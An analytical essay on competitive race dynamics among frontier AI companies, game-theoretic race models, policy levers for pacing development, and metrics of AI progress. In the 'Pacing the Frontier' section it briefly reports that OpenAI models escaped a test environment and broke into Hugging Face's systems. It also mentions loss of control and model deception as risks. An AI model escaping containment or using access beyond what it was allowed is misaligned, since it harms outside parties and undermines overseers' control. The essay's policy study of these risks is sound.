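# Corporate structure and government oversight as ways to change the race in AI development

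## The race between frontier AI companies and where it can be changed

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of such companies now compete closely, and many people who work at them think the competition makes the companies move faster and take less care than they otherwise would. Race dynamics is the usual name for the incentives that lead competing developers to hurry or cut corners more than they would if the same limit applied to all of them. Fast progress alone is not evidence of race dynamics, since a company with no rivals might also move fast because its products sell.

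### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

Several large American companies build their own models, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips. An agreement among three companies would therefore cover most of the American frontier, but a comparable agreement in China would have to include more companies.

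A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, and leads are short. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Outside measurements agree fairly well. The best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

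Which company leads also depends on the skill being measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics but scores 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, calculates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. These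 comparisons use released models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between their best in-house models could be larger or smaller.

Frontier AI companies compete for customers because revenue attracts capital, which buys computing power. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year and its commitments to computing power at about $895 billion, compared with about $750 billion for OpenAI. The companies also bid for the same researchers and compete for the lead in automated AI research, meaning AI systems that develop their successors. By June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

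This last contest may matter most for race dynamics. In an ordinary product market, a rival can copy a good idea and catch up. But if a better model speeds up work on the next one, a lead of a few months might widen instead, and the prize (the extra value a developer gains by arriving first) would grow.

### Why a careful company may still hurry

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, is an early statement of the problem. Safety effort, meaning the staff, computing power and time a developer uses to make its models less likely to cause harm, could instead go towards developing them faster. If first place is worth more than second, and second more than third, a company can improve its expected rank by shifting some effort from safety to speed. This lowers its rivals' expected ranks, so they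 do the same. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

This is a collective action problem, because the companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by not doing so. Askell and colleagues present it as a two-company table with letters for the payoffs. The table below uses made-up numbers instead, to make the mechanism easier to see. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

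| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 points by cutting corners and 3 by taking care. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 point by cutting corners too and 0 by taking care. So A does one point better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both cut corners for this reason, they get 1 point each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both took care.

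More generally, call A's payoff *a* when both take care, *b* when only A does, *c* when only A cuts corners, and *d* when both do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will take care. Then A does best to take care if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five ways to encourage cooperation: raising trust (*p*), raising the gains from shared care (*a*), raising the payoff for a company that takes care alone (*b*), lowering the reward for exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and lowering the payoff from shared carelessness (*d*).

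These do not all work the same way. If a regulator fines any company that cuts corners two points, *c* falls to 2 and *d* to −1, and taking care comes out one point ahead whatever A believes about B. If there is no fine, but customers leave a careless company whenever a careful one is available, *c* falls to 2 and *d* stays at 1, because customers have nowhere to go when both are careless. A then does best to take care only if *p* is above one half. Its choice therefore depends on its beliefs about B, and a measure would have to give each company some way of checking on the other.

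Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and they mostly do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already penalize them for failures. They add that companies can cooperate on safety by holding to a shared standard and still compete on products and research.

The table simplifies a lot. Real companies choose how much care to take, not just whether to take it, and they may cut corners unintentionally. They also interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because each can reward or punish the other's earlier conduct. Very rapid progress could remove that advantage by making the race more like a single round. The argument also assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that in many markets it is not, since later entrants can copy the leader's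 research and learn from its mistakes. But they expect the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close together, and the leading American companies are now nearly level. Formal race models make this reasoning more precise.

The table applies even to companies that care about more than money. A company may put safety first and still hurry if it thinks that whoever overtakes it will be less careful. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, argues that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly, and only about 60% when someone else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. That seems right given those numbers. But every company that believes itself the most careful will reach the same conclusion, and they cannot all be the most careful. Each may then keep racing for good reasons, even if all of them would prefer a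 slower race.

The race also creates danger that the companies have no interest of their own in reducing. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on people who neither built the model nor bought it. The hazard externality is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. Even two companies that cooperated perfectly with each other might ignore it.

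### Can competition reward safety?

Some people in the industry think competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

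The economics of product safety supports part of this. Buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, and a company that expects to deal with them for years has a reputation to protect. Businesses that delegate work to AI agents have good reason to want reliable ones.

But this mechanism works only on harms that buyers and recruits can see and care about. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of a complex model, and a customer who would pay to avoid losing its own files may pay nothing to protect strangers. Amodei's evidence is also one executive's account of his own company's recruiting. He himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and grants that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, whose lead in turn speeds up the whole field. Competition therefore seems likely to improve reliability but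 much less likely to address the hazard externality.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 many employees of frontier AI developers described the race in much the same terms as the 2019 paper. Their short public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

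thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints the text. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back joint work among countries on the means, both technical and political, to "deliberately pace the frontier". Pacing means deliberately holding the speed of frontier development below what is possible, without necessarily stopping.

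So they wanted the means to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) makes the same point in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Experts told her that a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the day of publication, counts 1,134 signatories, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, a US congressman's message of support. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. One rough tally in thezvi's post, with staff numbers from LinkedIn,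 puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They were a small minority of staff, then, though with many senior people among them. The same post notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped their scope would stay limited. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text understates the danger by presenting AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care.

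The statement gives regulators fairly strong evidence of how insiders see their incentives, because employees of fiercely competing companies signed the same description. It is weaker evidence of what those companies would give up, since signing committed nobody to slow down.

### Pace, safety, and where a measure can act

Pace is how fast the most capable models improve. A measure can change either pace or how safely companies build the models, with little effect on the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out a three-step plan for slowing down, Amodei (2026) argues that the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would therefore have had little to study in the extra months. If so, a pause would have slowed progress but done very little for safety. Legislators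 might still have used the time, and Amodei counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now. But that benefit would also have depended on what people did with the delay, which can't be inferred from its length.

A measure meant to change the race can act at any of these points:

- control of the company, since owners and directors decide how much harm to outsiders weighs against the gains from speed;
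- the units inside it, because the division of staff, computing power and authority between them affects how much care the company takes at a given speed;
- agreements among companies, which can raise each one's confidence that the others will take care too;
- law, and in particular a common rule, a limit that binds every developer in the race alike;
- the value of winning and the cost of harm, where taxes can shrink the prize and liability can return part of the hazard externality to the company that causes it;
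- the number of competitors, which affects how many companies have to cooperate and how closely they press on one another.

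## Predicting which way a measure will push

A measure aimed at one of these points may also affect something else. For example, a rule that makes companies reveal how capable their models are could reassure rivals, or it could show them that they can catch the leader. A formal race model helps because its assumptions about what each developer wants and knows let us calculate what a self-interested developer would do. No such model is accurate enough to forecast the actual race, but anyone who claims that a measure will slow the race should be able to say which quantity in the model it changes and in which direction that shifts the developer's choice.

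### How much care a racing team takes

Much of the later literature extends or disputes a simple model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

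A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

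Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s·e*, since the team gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival does. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

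*s·e*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*e·n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
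| 3 teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and one way to lower it is to give the losers a share of the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model with a promise by every company to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race is then less bad, and in theory this can lead every team to choose complete safety while raising all their expected payoffs. The promise would work only if the companies believed the winner would actually pay.

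Extra teams usually make things worse. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), for example, a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

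Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. The opposite case, where they know everything, shows why. Suppose the best team leads the runner-up by Δ and takes care *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below *s* − Δ. It gains from doing so only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader is therefore secure as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and it takes exactly that much care. With enmity (*e*) at 1 and a lead of 0.1, it takes a tenth of full precautions. The leading American companies are nearly level and know it, which is about the worst position in this model.

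I would not base a policy of secrecy on this result, because it depends on the assumption that even the slightest lead wins the race outright.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races that differ in how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close. Publishing capability comparisons should therefore reduce competition in a race with a clear leader, but may intensify it in a close one.

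The Armstrong model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but laggards can cause one too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind may use it sooner.

### What a month of delay has to buy

Nothing in the Armstrong model determines how long development takes, so it cannot show how a measure affects pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models pace but fixes each company's safety effort at 5% of its computing power. Each company chooses how much computing power to put into capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists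 in every field.

The danger is a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, that wipes out every company's stake. Its hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not already occurred. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Delay lowers *H* because safety research continues during the extra months, and what researchers learn lowers the hazard at every later stage. In Gan's numbers, a year of this research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also raises *H*, because a slower company spends longer running models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. If researchers learned nothing, *V* would be negative and going slower would add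 to the danger, so a pause that also stopped safety research would fail.

The other symbols describe what a company stands to gain from speed:

- *N* is the number of companies, here three.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- *B* is what each surviving company is worth at the end even if it does not win, and Π is the prize.
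- π is the prize's share of the whole industry's final value, Π/(Π + *N·B*). Gan sets it at one half, which makes the prize worth 3*B*.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, 0.075 a month. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by exp(κ), or about 1.08. A year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

If a company that is level with its two rivals chooses to arrive a month later, it loses 0.25% of its stake to discounting. Its chance of the prize also falls from one in three by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², or about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3*B*, the expected loss from that lower chance is 0.05*B*. The company's total stake is *B* plus a one-third chance of 3*B*, or 2*B*, so this loss is 2.5% of the stake. The total loss from waiting is *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75%.

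In return, the company is more likely to survive. But its own research carries only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so if it alone waits a month, cumulative hazard falls by *V*/*N*. Its rivals gain from that reduction too, and the company ignores their gain. It therefore waits only if *V*/*N* is at least the cost of waiting. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *N·r* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule, every company waits the same month. The industry gets the whole of *V*, and no company's odds of winning change, because those odds depend only on relative arrival dates. The only remaining loss is from discounting, so the industry as a whole accepts the month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

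For three companies the racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under a common rule. Of that 8.3%, 0.25% comes from discounting, 0.50% from the hazard externality, and 7.5% from the contest for the prize. These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, *H*, not probability. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, cutting *H* by 0.083 lowers that chance by about two percentage points. So three companies, each acting sensibly in its own interest, could all turn down a month of delay that would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost two points.

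The difference in hurdles leads to very different speeds:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

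The last row describes a near-halt lasting almost six years, and it is hard to imagine a legislature imposing one. The row with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a politically possible rule would achieve on these assumptions, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026 that offered the figures "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and set κ so that this was their best choice. At that speed a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest, so the 7.5% is a residual. It would also include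 anything else that makes companies hurry, such as each one's belief that it is the most careful.

The model adds a comparison with other rules, and the results depend on the assumed danger. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, still almost seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the first case.

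The lower figure also changes which measure works best. With a 75% risk, removing the contest would bring the danger down to 12%, while making each company bear the full hazard of its own research would bring it down only to 33%. With a 25% risk, the same changes would leave roughly 10% and 8%. So someone who thinks catastrophe very likely has more reason to go after the prize, and someone who thinks it less likely has at least as much reason to make companies pay for the danger they create. (Gan estimates the contest's share of the gap between racing and a common rule at 65% in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk one, averaging over the order in which the two causes disappear.)

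The exercise does not work if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push companies past the assumed speed without any contest. Gan notes that the median risks in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier.

The length of the takeoff period also matters. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. With κ left at 0.075, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put as much computing power as they can into research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more.

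In this model, safety measures reduce risk, but racing companies lose some of the benefit by moving faster. If each month of safety research taught 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But racing companies respond by speeding up, raising research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, lowers racing risk to about 54%. Combining that requirement with a common rule on research lowers it to 4%.

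### When restraint can sustain itself

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps to it. Real companies can watch and respond to each other, which is sometimes enough to keep the pace slower without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the hazard does not fall as the gap between capability and the threshold widens.

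A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing carries the frontier away from the threshold at speed 1 − *g*, while pacing means that both companies move along the threshold at speed *g*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold in one number, the effective hazard λ. An equilibrium is a pair of plans from which neither company gains by departing alone, and which equilibria exist depends on λ:

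- **Only racing**, when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). The extra profit growth when both race outweighs the danger, so either company would abandon a slowdown.
- **Both racing and pacing**, when λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Both companies would rather pace together, but a company facing a rival that always races does better to race too.
- **Only pacing**, when λ is above (1 − *g*)α. The danger is so great that a company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

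As a made-up example, suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is a constant 0.6 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If safety advances at a fifth of full racing speed, the cutoffs are 0.8 and 1.6. The hazard is below both, so pacing cannot last. At half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard falls between them, so either pacing or perpetual racing is possible. At nine tenths, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. The hazard is above both, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

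A regulator would want to know whether the companies could settle into either racing or pacing, or only into racing. If both are possible, changing what each company expects of the other may be enough, and an agreement with good monitoring could do that. If only racing is possible, the same agreement would collapse unless it also changed the payoffs. Timing also matters, because even where pacing is an equilibrium, companies that start far above the safety threshold may keep racing. To wait for safety to catch up, they would have to give up too much growth and remain exposed in the meantime.

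In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because a company that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. In Gan's model, faster safety progress makes companies speed up. Both effects seem plausible. Requiring more safety research probably reduces risk on balance, but it may not slow the race.

Unreleased models make restraint harder because rivals cannot see them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* before a rival can see a new capability. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development. With a six-month lag and safety advancing at half speed, the lead would be three months of full-speed development. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low, and can survive any lag if the hazard is high enough. In between, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. Outside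 evaluators who work within the companies and report on unreleased models could shorten the lag.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how many corners to cut. Companies that can respond to each other can also use it to check that a rival is holding back, which makes restraint possible. A disclosure rule meant to support this checking should focus more on whether companies are keeping to a limit than on who is ahead.

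Even then, monitoring can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models companies that can never restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival is the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and with faster detection a company loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, which returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

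Safety warnings also give rivals information about a company's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders could act on that, but rivals could conclude that Anthropic had pulled ahead. In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a rival sometimes speeds up after a warning even though the warning proves that the danger is real. Paying companies to report dangers produces more warnings, but can also make a rival more likely to speed up after each one. If a company's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall, since otherwise it would have kept quiet. A subsidized company might report even when doing so raises the risk. Adding a confidential reporting channel can reduce the chance that a public warning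 prompts a rival to speed up.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Across 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round.

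Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All these patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests found nothing, and company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a short game. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that seeing a rival take care could matter as much as a larger private penalty.

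### Matching a measure to a parameter

The table shows where each kind of measure enters these models. The predictions assume that nothing else changes.

| Kind of measure | What it changes | Predicted effect on pace | Predicted effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule on capability research | Replaces the hurdle *N·r* + κ(*N* − 1)π with *r* | Slower | Safer, if safety research continues |
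| Profit-sharing, or a tax on the winner | Lowers the prize share π and enmity *e* | Slower | More care |
| Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model | Lowers κ | Slower | Safer, through slower pace |
| Liability, or directors who count harm to others | Raises the share of the hazard that a company counts | Slower | More care |
| Owners with longer horizons | Lowers *r* | Slightly slower | Slightly safer |
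| Required safety effort | Raises safety learning, or *g* | Faster in Gan; easier to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh | Safer, less whatever goes into speed |
| Evaluators inside companies | Shortens the lag *L* | Usually easier to hold back | Safer if restraint holds |
| Publishing capabilities or warnings | What companies know about their rivals | Either way | Either way, though defenders can act on warnings |
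| Merging or splitting companies | *N* | Usually slower with fewer | Usually safer with fewer |

Many real measures belong in more than one row. A law that requires safety audits and publishes the results would increase safety effort, but each company would also learn how advanced its rivals are. Longer horizons achieve little in Gan's example because discounting enters the racing hurdle only as *N·r*. Even a discount rate of zero would lower the hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.5%.

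The models leave out much that matters to a regulator. Gan's companies consider the risk to their own stakes, and the hazard externality covers only the losses of other developers. The calculation excludes deaths and damage outside the industry, so even the common rule in Gan's table may allow more danger than the public would accept. It also excludes the benefits that customers would lose from a slowdown, and counting those would favor a looser rule.

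Gan's model also leaves out revenue. Serving customers adds nothing to a company's payoff, and computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Real companies need revenue to buy more computing power, so a limit on research could slow its growth if customers lose interest in older models, or speed it up if companies use the freed capacity to sell more.

None of these models includes a group of foreign developers who are several months behind, aren't bound by the domestic rule, and can learn from what the leaders release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed however much the companies spend on it, so an analyst has to estimate separately how much a given safety requirement would raise *g*.

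Finally, real companies disagree about how dangerous their work is, unlike the companies in the models. A company that puts the risk at 2% will turn down a delay that looks worthwhile to a rival that puts it at 50%. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the race even if the incentives in the table stayed the same.

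## Measuring pace, leads and safety effort

To test any of these predictions, a regulator needs to know the pace, leads and safety effort before a measure took effect and how they changed afterwards. The companies hold most of this data, and even good data may not show why they changed. A company that tests its models for less time than it used to may be giving in to competitive pressure, or it may have found a faster way to test.

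### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

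*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

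In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An intervention that lengthened the doubling time to six months would cut annual growth to fourfold, a large enough change to notice.

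Smaller changes would be much harder to see. METR warned in May that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it needed new ones. Switching tasks in the middle of an evaluation could look like a change in pace. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

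Time horizons are also weak evidence about work that a computer can't grade. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, benchmarks would overstate the pace of progress as well as the level, whereas a constant gap would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether progress has slowed.

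### Pretraining loss

A second measure, pretraining loss, comes from an earlier stage of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to make it better at tasks such as coding.

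Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be 1.04. This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here about 2.8, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

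Companies rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist did on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for pacing, while conceding that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

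This might mean that AI systems are speeding up AI research, but OpenAI may also just have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research producing results at once. If this explanation is right, the rate should fall again once OpenAI has caught up. If legislators capped pretraining just as that happened, loss would start falling more slowly and the cap would get credit for a slowdown it did not cause.

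In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that perplexity scores depend on the tokenizer and training data, which makes it hard to compare companies. OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. For now, perplexity is most useful for tracking one company over time.

Even then it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The measures of pace can also differ on when progress sped up. METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broad capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to a Swedish news summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). They hypothesized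 that models differ in how well they use additional output.

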